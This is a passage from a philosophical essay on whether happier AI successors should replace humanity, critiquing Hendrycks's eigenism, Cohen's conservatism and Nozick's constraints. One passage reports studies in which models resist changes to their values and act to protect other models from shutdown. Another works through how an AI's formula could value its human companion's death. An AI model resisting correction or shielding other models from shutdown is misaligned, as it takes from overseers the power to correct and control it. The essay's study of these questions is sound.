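Special obligations could also favour successors, because humans will have made them. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2015) argues that we would probably owe more to artificial minds that resembled us in every morally relevant way than we ordinarily owe to human strangers. It compares this duty to a parent's duty to a child, or a god's duty to its creatures. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel 2024) extends the argument to artificial life more broadly and adds the comparison of an owner's duty to a pet.

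The comparison with parents is plausible because someone who makes a mind decides whether it exists, what it needs and how easily it can suffer. If it turns out miserable, its maker, unlike a stranger, can't claim to have had no part in its misery.

In the weighted formula, humans' duties to the successors they make could cancel the priority that humans give one another. With a weight of 2,000 for humans and 1 for successors, each replacement in Hong's sequence is a net loss, because it loses 2,000 and gains 1,000. If humans also give successors a parental weight of 10, the gain rises to 10,000, and the weight for humans would have to exceed 10,000 to block replacement.

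Parents' duties have limits, however. Nobody has a duty to have children simply because they would owe a great deal to any they had, so a maker's duties give us no reason to create successors. And parents owe their children a good start in life, not everything they own. A father whose grown son is thriving doesn't wrong him by staying in his own house, even if the son would enjoy it more. By the same standard, makers might have to ensure that successors have decent lives, but would not have to disappear for their sake.

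Scheffler's prerogative fares worse, because he suggests an exception to it. If I voluntarily do something that creates a special obligation, such as making a promise, I ordinarily lose the right to put my own interests ahead of the interests of those I am now obligated to. I may neglect the obligation only when this would be better overall. If making a mind creates such an obligation, its makers could no longer appeal to the prerogative when their interests conflict with the mind's. Neglecting the obligation would also rarely be better overall if the mind were a super-beneficiary, since favoring its interests would usually do more good.

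Who makes the successors also matters. A few companies might build the first ones, while most people have no say. A farmer who has never used a computer hardly has a parent's duties to a mind that engineers built on another continent. The engineers could then owe their creations more than other humans do, and might have conflicting duties to their creations and their neighbours.

### Whose group would an artificial agent favour?

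An artificial agent given the rule "favour your own group" would presumably favour artificial minds, because "your" is Korsgaard's variable and refers to a different group when the agent isn't human. Panickssery noticed a similar limit to her own argument, writing in a comment that it would be weird to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. She hoped instead that people would agree on a right to prefer their own families, and on wanting the species to exist. An AI could accept the right to prefer one's own family and still prefer other AIs.

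The rule would therefore have to name the beneficiaries. The simplest version is "Favour humans", but that no longer depends on who is acting. It amounts to giving humans more moral weight, which an AI has no evident reason to accept.

"Favour your creators" at least refers to a relationship that the AI has. Broad thought we have especially strong duties to people who have deliberately benefited us at some sacrifice to themselves, and an AI with a good life might see its creators in this way. But a company that builds an AI to sell its labour isn't a very convincing benefactor. The rule might also lead the AI to favour the company over everybody else. Once AIs design new AIs, the new AIs' creators will not be human. We could widen "creators" to include everyone whose writing the AI learned from, but most of those people never meant to benefit it.

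Engineers could train an AI to want to serve humans without giving it reasons to. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza worry especially about the temptation to build AI that has human-level moral standing and a built-in desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its creators. This is a serious objection to building a mind that would gladly die to spare its owner some trouble, but a weaker objection to building one that is fond of people, since human parents also raise their children to care about the family. Hendrycks tries to give the AI a reason as well as a feeling, proposing that it would care about humans because it shares a history and part of its identity with them.

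In *Eigenism*, Hendrycks cites Mazeika and colleagues (2025) as evidence that more capable AI models have more coherent preferences and resist arbitrary changes to their values. He cites Ren and colleagues (2026) for the finding that models distinguish better from worse states for themselves and try to avoid the worse ones. According to his summary of Potter and colleagues (2026), models also show more affinity for systems that share their traits and act to protect other models from being shut down.

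These findings fit the prediction that an AI would treat other AIs as its own group. But models learn from human writing, which is full of stories about loyalty to one's own kind, so they may be imitating us. The fact that a model protects another from shutdown also doesn't show how many units of human welfare it would give up for one unit of AI welfare, which is the number needed to specify mₐ(i). Developers can also change a model's preferences by training it differently, so today's models may be weak evidence about successors.

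### Is it still utilitarianism?

Broad thought that utilitarians have to be neutralists, who reject special duties, because utilitarians believe the right act is always the one with the best results, and special duties sometimes require acts with worse results. A utilitarian can still recommend that people look after their own as a means to the greatest total welfare. Henry Sidgwick argued that each of us knows our own needs best and works hardest when our own interests are at stake. Scheffler distinguishes this advice from his prerogative, which applies even when favouring one's own lowers the total. Sidgwick's argument would do little to protect humanity, because a successor might understand human needs better than humans do, and might still produce more welfare by spending resources on other successors.

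Hammerton describes a kind of theory that stays closer to utilitarianism than Scheffler's self-described hybrid view. It still requires each agent to produce the best available outcome, but "best" means best relative to that agent. With the weighted formula, such a theory would still add up welfare and nothing else. But it would not count everyone equally, so it wouldn't be total utilitarianism as Bentham or Sidgwick understood it.

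If agents give extra weight to their own group's welfare, humans and their successors no longer share a common goal. Suppose a human and a successor disagree about who should have the last habitable continent. Total utilitarianism gives them both the same answer, but with agent-relative weights, each may have a duty to secure the continent for its own group. Unless they can find a bargain that is better for both groups, the theory gives neither of them a reason to back down.

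## Hendrycks's proposal to weight welfare by shared identity

In June 2026, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed eigenism, a theory that aims to give humans and their successors less to fight over by having each side count the other as partly itself. An eigenist still adds up everyone's welfare, but first multiplies each being's welfare by its connectedness to the eigenist, meaning how much of the eigenist's identity that being carries. A wife who remembers twenty years of shared life carries a good deal of her husband's identity, while a stranger carries almost none.

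Hendrycks starts from Parfit's idea that what matters in personal identity comes in degrees. A man with severe dementia keeps the same body while losing the memories, habits and values that made up his character. For an AI that engineers can copy, pause or merge, "Is this still me?" may have no yes-or-no answer. Hendrycks therefore treats the self as a pattern of information, concentrated in one body or computer but partly present in others. Parfit used the idea that identity comes in degrees to undermine egoism and defend utilitarianism, but Hendrycks uses it to extend self-interest to other people.

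### How eigenism sets the weights

For an agent with pattern u, the value of an outcome is

S = Σ cᵤ(i) · wᵢ

where cᵤ(i) is the connectedness of being i to that pattern. If the agent's own connectedness is 1 and everyone else's is 0, the formula gives egoism. If everyone's is 1, it gives total utilitarianism. Hendrycks wants something in between.

He measures connectedness with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result among those who produced it. If all the beings that hold some part of the pattern line up in a random order, each gets credit for the information that none ahead of it has supplied. A being's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If three beings hold the same memory, each comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit for that memory. A being's connectedness is its Shapley value divided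 by the total amount of information in the pattern.

Suppose Ruth's pattern consists of 100 equally important memories. She alone holds 60, she shares 30 with her husband Tom, and she, Tom and eight neighbours all hold the last 10.

| | Credit for the 60 | Credit for the 30 | Credit for the 10 | Connectedness to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 15 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Tom | 0 | 15 | 1 | 0.16 |
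| Each neighbour | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

Ruth should give up one unit of her own welfare if this would give Tom more than 4.75 units, or a neighbour more than 76.

The shares in the last column add up to 1 once we count all eight neighbours. Hendrycks calls this the conservation of identity, and it makes S a weighted average of welfare. If everyone had an equal share, the theory would match the average view, not the total view. Conservation also means that one being's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If engineers made an exact copy of Ruth, she and the copy would each have a connectedness of about 0.41, and Tom's would fall from 0.16 to 0.11, even though he had lost no memories.

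Hendrycks says that this penalty for redundancy isn't essential to eigenism. His main argument against replacement depends on it, though.

### The mayor and the utility monster

Hendrycks also applies the formula to communities. A city's pattern is made up of its laws, its local history and the trust between its residents. He thinks public officials act as trustees for this pattern, so they should ask who carries it and how well those carriers are doing.

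Hendrycks imagines that the mayor of Chicago could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer for a digital utility monster, whose euphoria would be thousands of times more intense than anything humans can feel. A utilitarian mayor would sell if the machine gained more than the residents lost. He thinks most of us would see this as a betrayal because the machine has no connection to Chicago.

If its connectedness is exactly zero, no amount of bliss can justify the sale, but its agony wouldn't count either. In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects that eigenism ignores any conscious being that shares no information with the agent.

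A machine that had learned from human writing would share at least a language and some general knowledge with the residents. Suppose this gave it a tenth of an average resident's connectedness. The mayor should then sell the parks if the machine would gain more than ten times as much welfare as the residents would lose in total. It might well gain that much, since its euphoria would be thousands of times more intense than ours. So the theory either gives the machine's suffering no weight or leaves the parks at risk.

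### Why a vast, barely happy population counts for little

Hendrycks's mathematical argument concerns an AI version of the Repugnant Conclusion. He compares a billion joyful human lives with a hundred trillion AI lives that are barely worth living.

He then asks what would happen if a community of N people, each with welfare w_old, added M newcomers, each with welfare w_new. The newcomers know nobody's private history and share only generic information with the community, such as its language and common knowledge. Let g be the fraction of the community's pattern that is generic.

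1. Everybody holds the generic information, so each of the N + M individuals gets g/(N + M) of the credit.
2. The newcomers together get g × M/(N + M), which is always less than g. If their welfare is positive, they contribute less than g × w_new in total, however many of them there are.
3. Their share comes out of the existing members' shares. The community's total therefore changes by

ΔS = M/(N + M) × g × (w_new − w_old)

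Since the newcomers are less happy than the existing members, the change is negative. Suppose g is 0.1, each human has a welfare of 100 and each of the hundred trillion AIs has a welfare of 1. The community's total then falls from 100 to about 90.1. On the total view, the same addition would raise total welfare about a thousandfold.

This is a big advantage over the individual curves, which all failed because there could be so many successors. Under eigenism, a trillion generic successors who are just as happy as humans add nothing to the community's total. Replacing the humans with them would destroy nine tenths of that total, because nobody would carry the rest of the pattern.

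Eigenism also gives unborn humans an advantage they lack under person-affecting views. Hendrycks regards future generations as continuations of the present pattern, so we can have a reason to leave them a good world even if we cannot identify anyone a bad one would harm. A child who grows up in Chicago will carry more of the city's pattern than a generic successor would, which counts against letting humanity fade out. But the advantage shrinks over time because each generation passes on only part of what it received. Hendrycks expects beings a million years from now to be alien to us.

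### Successors happier than humans

Hendrycks assumes in his derivation that the newcomers are less happy than the community's existing members. He doesn't work through the case of super-beneficiaries, who might be much happier. If w_new is greater than w_old, the last factor in his formula is positive, so adding the newcomers raises the community's total.

The figures in this table follow from Hendrycks's formula but are not his own. They are based on the assumptions that g is 0.1, humans have a welfare of 1, and the successors have a welfare of 1,000 and vastly outnumber the humans. The successors then get nearly all the credit for the generic tenth of the pattern, and humans keep the other nine tenths.

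| Who exists | Humans' contribution | Successors' contribution | Community's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 100 | 100.9 |
| Successors only | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Adding the successors makes the total about a hundred times larger. Once they exist, losing every human would lower the total by less than 1%. If the resources humans had used could raise the successors' welfare from 1,000 to 1,010, the total without humans would be 101, and replacement would be the best of these outcomes. Eigenism would therefore recommend replacement in this case, although Hendrycks writes in his essay for AI Frontiers that it "does not recommend replacing humans".

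A world of generic successors outranks a world of humans when the successors are more than 1/g times as happy. If g is 0.1, that means more than ten times as happy. Hendrycks's estimates for a single person suggest a smaller g, since all foreign strangers together hold only about 1.3% of that person's pattern. If this is a fair guide, successors would have to be about 77 times as happy as humans. Hong supposes that they are 100 times as happy. However, g is probably higher for a community than for a person, because more of a community's pattern is public.

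It would also rise if people followed Hendrycks's advice. He wants society to assimilate AIs by giving them particular roles, local histories and lasting relationships, and to keep them from having much autonomy until then. This seems a sensible precaution, but assimilated AIs would carry more of the community's pattern. If they came to share half of it, the formula would favour replacing humans with AIs that were only a little more than twice as happy.

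### What Hendrycks could add

In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests applying a prioritarian curve to each being's welfare before multiplying by connectedness, which would limit how much extreme happiness counts. With one of his curves, the natural logarithm of w + 1, the humans-only world in the table scores 0.693, slightly above the successors-only world's 0.691. The successors-only world would score higher if the successors' welfare were above 1,023.

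A steeper curve from the same family is 1 − 1/(w + 1), which never reaches 1. With this curve, the humans-only world scores 0.5, a world with both humans and generic successors scores about 0.55, and a world with only generic successors can never score more than 0.1. Eigenism would therefore rank adding happy newcomers above keeping the humans-only world, but would rank replacing humans below it, even if the newcomers were a million times happier than we are.

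A curve can do this here, although it couldn't in an ordinary sum, because the fixed shares already account for the number of successors and the curve only has to account for their happiness. This looks like the most promising way to repair the theory, but it has drawbacks. Raising a successor's welfare from 1,000 to 10,000 would count for almost nothing. And if AIs came to share more than half of the community's pattern, a sufficiently happy population of them could outrank humanity again. Hendrycks considers the curve illuminating but plausibly unnecessary, though he seems to need it if successors can be much happier than humans.

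His more elaborate version would not work as well, because it gives different curves to different beings. A spouse whose memories exist nowhere else gets a strongly bent curve, and an AI with a backup gets a nearly straight one. Further happiness for humans would count for little, while a backed-up successor with a welfare of 1,000 would still count for nearly 1,000.

Hendrycks hopes that this version would give irreplaceable people something like an absolute right not to be sacrificed. If death puts a person's welfare at 0, the logarithm of their welfare falls to minus infinity, and no finite gain to others can make up for it. But he then adds 1 to welfare before taking the logarithm, to extend the formula to negative welfare. A welfare of 0 now gives the logarithm of 1, which is 0, so the loss is no longer infinite. To keep the right, he would have to choose a different formula or state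 the right as a separate rule.

He could also decide that beings below some minimum connectedness don't count at all. That would exclude generic successors, along with their suffering. It would probably exclude most humans too, since Hendrycks estimates a foreign stranger's connectedness at less than two trillionths.

### Whether a connected AI would protect people

Eigenism is also meant to guide AIs. Hendrycks argues that we can't rely on controlling machines much more capable than we are, and points out that human infants do rather well without controlling their parents. He proposes "identity engineering", giving an AI a long, private history with a particular person so that it counts the person as part of itself. He thinks it would be dangerous for a single model to serve hundreds of millions of people in the same way, because it would have hardly any connection to each of them. Personal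 AIs with private memories would therefore be a safety measure.

The proposal might work psychologically, but the formula doesn't support it very well. Suppose an AI shares 60% of its pattern with a human companion and holds the other 40% alone. The shared part gives each of them 0.3, so the AI's connectedness to its own pattern is 0.7 and the human's is 0.3. If the AI has a welfare of 1,000 and the human has a welfare of 1, the AI values the situation at 700.3. If the human dies and the AI remembers everything they shared, the shared part counts entirely toward the AI. Its connectedness then rises to 1 and the value to 1,000.

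This result comes from the dilution that counts against unhappy newcomers. If adding a less happy being to those who hold a memory makes things worse, removing one makes things better. Without the penalty for redundancy, the human's death would at least count as a loss. The AI would have a connectedness of 1 and the human 0.6, so the value would fall from 1,000.6 to 1,000. A tiny improvement in the AI's welfare could still make up for that.

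Hendrycks could reply that the AI would grieve, or that the human would have information the AI had never recorded and would keep having experiences worth sharing. He also expects AIs with other human companions to resist a system that threatened people, and argues that an AI that discarded its partner would look like an unreliable ally. Every AI will eventually become obsolete too, so each has some reason to support a norm of looking after its predecessors. These incentives are reasonable, but most would also apply to an AI unfamiliar with eigenism, because they depend on the AI being vulnerable or needing allies.

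### Similarity and love

Bentham's Bulldog thinks that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two people differ only in that one shares your favourite colour, eigenism gives you slightly more reason to care about that person. If two alien species are equally intelligent and feel equal pain, eigenism implies that you should care more about the one whose brains are more like ours. It also implies that a parent should save a stranger's child instead of their own if the stranger's child is more similar to them.

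Hendrycks does not appear to have published a reply. In his paper, he says that shared characteristics such as race provide "negligible reasons for rational concern", but Bentham's Bulldog answers that they shouldn't provide any reason at all. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread about Hendrycks's essay, raises a similar worry about sex, since people often seem more closely connected to others of their own sex.

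A better reply would be to count only information that two beings share because of a common history. Years of living together would then connect a father to his own child, but a coincidental taste for yellow would not connect anyone. This fits Hendrycks's emphasis on shared history. But it would give no weight to aliens who had never been in contact with us, even if they were in agony. It would also give adoptive parents no special reason to care for their baby on the day they brought her home.

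Another objection is that eigenism turns love into self-interest. Hendrycks writes that caring for others is "what self-interest looks like once you realize how far you actually extend". Bentham's Bulldog replies that a man should help his wife for her sake, not because she is partly him. And if each of us turned out to be a separate, indivisible soul, Hendrycks's reasoning would seem to imply that we should care only about ourselves.

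A defender of the formula could say that it counts the wife's own welfare, not just the pleasure her husband takes in it. On this reading, he has a reason to help her because she would benefit, and connectedness measures how strong that reason is. I think this is a better theory than the one Hendrycks describes, but it still gives the wrong answer when memories fade. If the wife develops dementia and forgets their life together, her connectedness to her husband falls and his reason to care for her weakens, but most people think he owes her at least as much as before.

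The dilution makes things worse. Suppose that Ruth and her neighbours have a welfare of 100 and that Tom, who is ill, has a welfare of 50. Ruth's weighted sum is 92. If Tom dies, the credit for the memories he held passes to the others, and the sum rises to 100, unless Ruth's grief lowers it again. Tom might also remember things about Ruth that she has forgotten, in which case his death would destroy part of her pattern. But whether his death is bad shouldn't depend on what he remembers about her.

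### Copies and misery

Hendrycks compares deleting 999 of an AI's 1,000 identical copies to closing browser tabs. Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to torture. If Bob is being tortured, creating a million more copies of him in the same state should count as a catastrophe. Under eigenism, the copies mostly divide the weight Bob already had, so creating them makes the outcome only a little worse.

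Extra victims add little weight. For example, if an agent shares 1% of their pattern with Bob and nobody else, the agent gets half the credit for it and Bob gets the other half, or 0.5% of the whole pattern. If there were a million more Bobs, all the Bobs together would get nearly the full 1%. The million extra victims would therefore no more than double the weight of Bob's suffering, and another million would add almost nothing. Hendrycks's curve is very steep for negative welfare, but the result is still multiplied by the same tiny shares.

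If he dropped the penalty for redundancy, which he says is optional, his answer to the Repugnant Conclusion would fail. If each of the hundred trillion barely happy AIs had a connectedness of 0.1 to the community, they would together contribute ten trillion, while a billion humans with a welfare of 100 could contribute at most a hundred billion.

The dilution also creates problems when everyone is miserable. Suppose that every existing person has a welfare of −100 and we add a vast number of people at −90. With g at 0.1, the community's total would rise from −100 to about −99, so under eigenism, adding all these miserable people is an improvement. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to the problems of the average view, which is fair because S is a weighted average.

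The theory doesn't fully escape the Repugnant Conclusion either. Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of −100, and we can add either ten billion people at 100 or an enormous number at 1. The first option brings the total to −90 and the second brings it to about −89.9. Under the theory, adding the barely happy people is better because it further reduces the weight given to the miserable people's welfare.

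Hendrycks could avoid both results by fixing the existing members' shares, so that newcomers got small shares without taking any from others. Adding people at −90 would then lower the total by about 9, and a vast barely happy population could still add only a limited amount. But the weights would no longer be Shapley values and would depend on who arrived first. Very happy successors would still add about 100 to a human total of 1.

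### The weight of a foreign stranger

In the appendix with his estimates, Hendrycks gives a typical person a connectedness of 0.576 to their own pattern and a foreign stranger a connectedness of 1.6 × 10⁻¹². Bentham's Bulldog concludes that, on this view, you matter about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger, which is the correct ratio of the two figures. Even at the ends of Hendrycks's ranges that make the ratio smallest, it is about 150 billion.

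Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative and says that some of the inputs are informed guesses. He also points out that strangers matter more when a policy affects all of them, because together they have about as much weight as a close friend or sibling. Even so, each of the 7.8 billion foreign strangers would have to gain about 45 units to justify a loss of one unit to you. Common-sense morality allows people to favour themselves, but far less than this.

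Eigenism requires people to put their own interests first, whereas Scheffler only permits it. As Bentham's Bulldog notes, someone who sacrificed more for strangers than the formula recommended would be acting wrongly under eigenism, even though most of us would admire them.

The forum commenter who worried about sexism also complains that the family dog has about 75% of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The estimates above give about 8%, though the commenter may have used a different version of the paper. It is still hard to accept that one dog should have 8% of the combined weight of nearly eight billion people.

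Hendrycks adds that we have much stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, since harming people brings blame, punishment and a bad conscience. This is plausible for humans who have to live with one another, but less reassuring about an AI powerful enough to ignore blame and punishment. If such an AI had no ties to particular people and distributed its concern as Hendrycks's typical person does, it would give each of us the concern that person gives a foreign stranger.

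## Protecting what already exists, and limits on what may be done for the total

Hong allows that there may be good reasons to keep humanity that do not depend on total welfare. He set them aside because he wanted an argument that would also persuade people who care only about welfare. Someone without that aim can count total welfare in the same way and add a second consideration. This could be that valuable things have a claim to be kept once they exist, even if something better could replace them, or that people have rights that nobody may violate to increase the total.

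### Cohen's bias towards what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping what is valuable, even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Cohen, a left-wing political philosopher, was defending a view about value, not conservative politics.

*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) explains the idea with a statue. Suppose that Michelangelo had carved his *David* from a uniquely rare material, and could now destroy the statue and use the material to make an even more beautiful *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep *David*. Anyone who would happily make the swap values the statue only as a container for beauty.

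Cohen gave two reasons for keeping things. Something can be valuable as the particular thing it is, like *David*, or it can matter because of its relation to us, like a bride's old wedding dress. He thought both reasons apply to human beings, who have a distinctive value and also "are us". He would not even want genetic engineering to remove all our faults, because faults such as envy are part of what we cherish.

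The appeal to "us" is a form of group loyalty, which a successor would not share. But a successor could agree that humans are valuable and already exist, just as we can want to keep a temple built by strangers. This gives protecting what already exists an advantage over simply giving humans more moral weight.

However, Cohen's bias is not absolute. As Pugh and colleagues explain, he accepted that we should sometimes replace a thing when the gain is large enough, though we should regret the loss. The bias would rule out killing everyone in Knutsson's *Suboptimal Paradise* for a tiny improvement, but it is much less clear that it would rule out killing them for a thousandfold gain.

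Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias. This might help humans, because he thought justice should remove the influence of luck on who gets what. If a human needs a hundred times as much to live on as a digital mind does, that is bad luck, and justice might entitle the human to a larger share.

### Nebel's alternative

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) says that Cohen's argument has a gap. Suppose you lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana in the course of getting another of her dresses, which is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. You didn't value the old dress merely as a means to something else, yet it isn't obvious that you have much to regret. So we can value a thing for its own sake and still accept a replacement.

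Cohen's principle also implies that we should keep things we should let go. Nobody has reason to preserve a sandcastle forever, or to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one is available.

Nebel proposes instead that we have reason to preserve something if it is worth caring about for its own sake and its preservation would be good for it. A person usually meets both conditions. A pleasant sensation doesn't, because we care about it for the sake of whoever feels it. The Nazi Party doesn't either, because although things could go well or badly for it, nobody has reason to want them to go well.

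He argues that an equally good replacement doesn't make up for the loss because existing can't be better for anyone than never existing, an assumption familiar from strong person-affecting views. On this assumption, successors don't benefit from being created, so they gain nothing that could offset what a person loses by being killed and replaced.

Nebel goes further than those views. He is inclined to extend his principle to artworks, friendships and ecosystems, which he thinks can also fare well or badly. If humanity as a whole can too, its extinction could be bad for it even if every human died content. Readers who find it odd to say that a break-up is bad for the friendship, and not just for the friends, will probably find this odd too. Nebel claims only that we have *some* reason to preserve such things, and doesn't say how much welfare we should give up to do so.

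### Whether utilitarianism treats people as interchangeable

Cohen's objection to treating things as containers is close to an old objection to utilitarianism. If only the total matters, it seems to make no difference who has the welfare. Nebel compares this view of value to mass, since no mass is lost when we replace a 3-gram object with another 3-gram object. On this view, no value is lost when a successor replaces an equally happy human.

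Chappell answered the objection in *Value Receptacles* (2015). If you exchange one ten-pound note for another, you should feel indifferent, because all you wanted was ten pounds. Suppose you can save only one of two drowning strangers, who have equally good lives ahead of them. A utilitarian who wanted only a high total would be just as indifferent about whom to save. But utilitarians can want each stranger to live for that stranger's own sake, which gives them a separate aim for every person. They should then feel torn, because saving one stranger does not compensate the other.

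Chappell's proposal does not change any of utilitarianism's verdicts. If replacing a human loses 1 unit of welfare and gains 1,000, Chappell's utilitarian still favours the replacement. The gain outweighs the loss from the human's death but does not cancel it, so regret is appropriate.

The reply gives a better account of why utilitarians reach these verdicts. They can care about individuals and still think that larger gains to others justify a loss. Opponents of replacement therefore have to argue that the trade itself is wrong, not just point out that people aren't containers. Chappell's point also weakens Cohen's case, since someone could love *David* as the particular statue it is and sadly conclude that *Eve* should replace it. But the reply doesn't make humanity any safer, because an AI that accepted Chappell's version of utilitarianism would be as willing to replace us as one that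 accepted a cruder version, though it would regret the loss more.

### The value of humanity's survival

A bias towards existing things does not obviously protect humanity if it chooses to die out. Pugh and colleagues point out that only particular humans exist today, and that future humans don't exist yet. They also think Cohen's view favours extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations. Protecting the species requires a reason to think humanity itself is worth keeping.

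Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that we should sustain humanity because it has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and not because we should maximise the number of happy lives. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, reports that Frick has in mind our capacities for language, reasoning, morality, art and science, and our sense of history. Frick adds that we can cherish something without wanting as many instances of it as possible. So someone can want humanity to continue without being committed to filling the universe with happy minds.

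Finneron-Burns replies that humanity is less like a monument than a forest, which survives only if new trees replace old ones. It is also unclear how many trees make a forest. If a catastrophe left only one man and one woman who could barely feed themselves, our species would still exist, but she thinks most of what people value about humanity would be gone. This is another reason to doubt Shiller's suggestion that a token number of humans would be enough.

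The harder problem is that successors could have all the capacities on Frick's list. Bostrom has defined humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and the philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agent that we give rise to. On these definitions, humanity could survive without any human beings. Finneron-Burns therefore includes human bodies in her definition, and suggests that these bodies matter because, as Williams argued, humans matter to us. But then the case for humanity's survival depends on a loyalty to humans that successors don't share.

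Cohen's idea offers a better answer. Perhaps we should value humanity as a particular thing with its own history, rather than as a set of capacities that something else might have. Cohen wanted to preserve All Souls, an old Oxford college, and a perfect new college would not be a reason to demolish it.

Protecting humanity requires some view of how much it can change and still be the same thing. Pugh and colleagues think All Souls College survived the arrival of plumbing and electricity, but that an incongruous glass tower in the main quad would spoil it, however slowly it was built. They conclude that changes should preserve a thing's form and function and our sense of its heritage. By this standard, replacing humanity with artificial successors, as Shiller proposes, would be a break with the past even if it took centuries. Improving humans would often be acceptable, because improving something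 is different from replacing it.

Scheffler approaches humanity's survival through what we already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he imagines that you will live a full life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He thinks many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see no point in work that will take another fifty years. This suggests that our interest in what we do depends more than we realise on other people living after us.

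It is less clear that those who live after us have to be human. A historian might be content with artificial readers, but the cancer researcher would not be content with artificial doctors who could finish the research, because no human patients would be left to benefit from it.

According to Nebel, Scheffler also holds that we have reason to preserve valuable things that we value. Valuing something involves being attached to it, and we can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet, so people today can be attached to humanity but not to successors nobody has made. Nebel objects that we should protect a great work of art or an ecosystem even if nobody appreciates it. If people raised artificial children and stopped caring whether there were any human ones, Scheffler's reason for preserving humanity would disappear when humanity most needed protection.

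### When the existing thing is bad

It is hard to believe that everything that exists has a claim to be kept. Nebel's principle excludes the Nazi Party, and Frick wants humanity to survive "in a flourishing state". Finneron-Burns imagines a future in which every human life is wretched, and argues that extinction would then not be a bad thing on Frick's view. But humanity does not have to be the best thing available to have such a claim. A species whose members mostly have decent lives could have one even if they are often envious and cruel.

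*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against giving humanity's existence any value beyond the welfare of future lives, on the grounds that doing so inevitably leads to conflicts. For example, suppose that humanity could survive only if the next ten generations were miserable. If its survival were valuable enough to justify this, we would be making people suffer for the sake of a species. If it were not, it might not seem valuable enough to justify giving up a thousandfold gain in welfare either.

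Someone could escape this dilemma by holding that misery matters much more than missing out on happiness. The value of humanity's survival might then outweigh the happiness of successors who are never made, but not justify ten generations of misery. This position is coherent, but it requires a further change to utilitarianism, which gives equal weight to a unit of suffering and a unit of lost happiness.

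### Status quo bias

People often prefer what they have simply because they have it, and Cohen's conservatism may look like a rationalization of this bias. We can test for the bias by imagining that artificial minds came first and are now deciding whether to replace themselves with humans. Someone who accepts Cohen's view should want the artificial minds to stay. Someone who would prefer humans in both cases simply favours humans and isn't a conservative in Cohen's sense.

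Several philosophers have tried to find a better basis than habit for the preference for what already exists. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, appeals to the pain of severing attachments. This is a sensible reason to keep a family home, but utilitarianism already counts that pain, and a large enough gain would outweigh it. Sass, in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that a consequentialist can explain many cases like Cohen's by treating historical significance as a source of value. This would favour keeping humanity, which has far more history than any newly built mind, at least until its successors had a long history of their own. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) holds that some things warrant conservation because of their own properties, which would avoid relying on the status quo.

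### When successors are the existing thing

Once successors exist, they too have a claim to be kept alive. Suppose we count an extra loss of 2,000 for each existing person destroyed, human or artificial. In Hong's sequence, replacing a human with ten new successors adds 999 to total welfare but incurs the extra loss, so it makes things worse. Now suppose the ten successors already exist and we have only enough resources to keep either them or the human alive.

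| Who dies | Welfare lost | Extra loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human | 1 | 2,000 | 2,001 |
| Ten successors | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

The rule that protected the human now favours the successors. Raising the extra loss wouldn't help, because it would always be counted ten times for the successors.

Existing digital minds might also need a lot of protection. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to delete obsolete minds and run newer ones on the same hardware. If these minds have welfare, it seems right to object to deleting them, and a bias towards existing things explains why. But a digital mind that would die young when it could live for a very long time may have an especially strong claim to more resources, which might have to come from humans.

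The bias could also protect successors who have already replaced humanity. Suppose they live in a world without humans and could bring humanity back from frozen embryos, but only by giving up some of their number. Nebel points out that Cohen's principle gives us reason to keep what exists and no reason to restore what it displaced. On that principle, if All Souls College became a Christian rock label, we would have some reason to keep the label. Nebel's own principle can support restoring the original, but he thinks we may also have reason not to destroy the replacement, and sometimes decisive reason to keep it. So someone who wanted to replace humanity could do it quickly and then appeal to the value of what now exists.

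### Nozick's side constraints

Nozick's side constraints limit what people may do, regardless of what exists. He contrasts them with a "utilitarianism of rights", which would require minimising the number of rights violations. Under that theory, a sheriff should punish an innocent man if this would stop a mob from killing several others. Side constraints forbid punishing him, even to prevent more violations by other people.

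Nozick's reason is that people live separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person gets the benefit. He argues that when one person suffers for the sake of others, no larger being both bears the loss and enjoys the gain. A constraint against killing forbids both of Knutsson's cases, and it forbids each step of Hong's sequence if the humans disappear by being killed.

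Nozick left open whether people may violate a constraint to avert a moral catastrophe. Few would want to let the whole world perish to avoid harming one innocent person. But if catastrophes are an exception, a utilitarian might say that losing a galaxy of blissful lives is one. One could answer that nobody suffers when successors are never made, but that answer would fail if a trillion successors already existed and were about to die for lack of energy.

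He also saw that constraints are hard to apply to risk. If imposing any risk of death on someone violated their rights, nobody would be allowed to drive a car. If only substantial risks violated rights, a company might be free to launch an AI with a small chance of killing everybody.

### Rights for some and welfare for the rest

Constraints can also be part of a hybrid theory. Nozick considered one he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Under this theory, we should maximise the total happiness of all living beings and may sacrifice animals when the benefits exceed the losses, but we may not sacrifice a person for the benefit of others.

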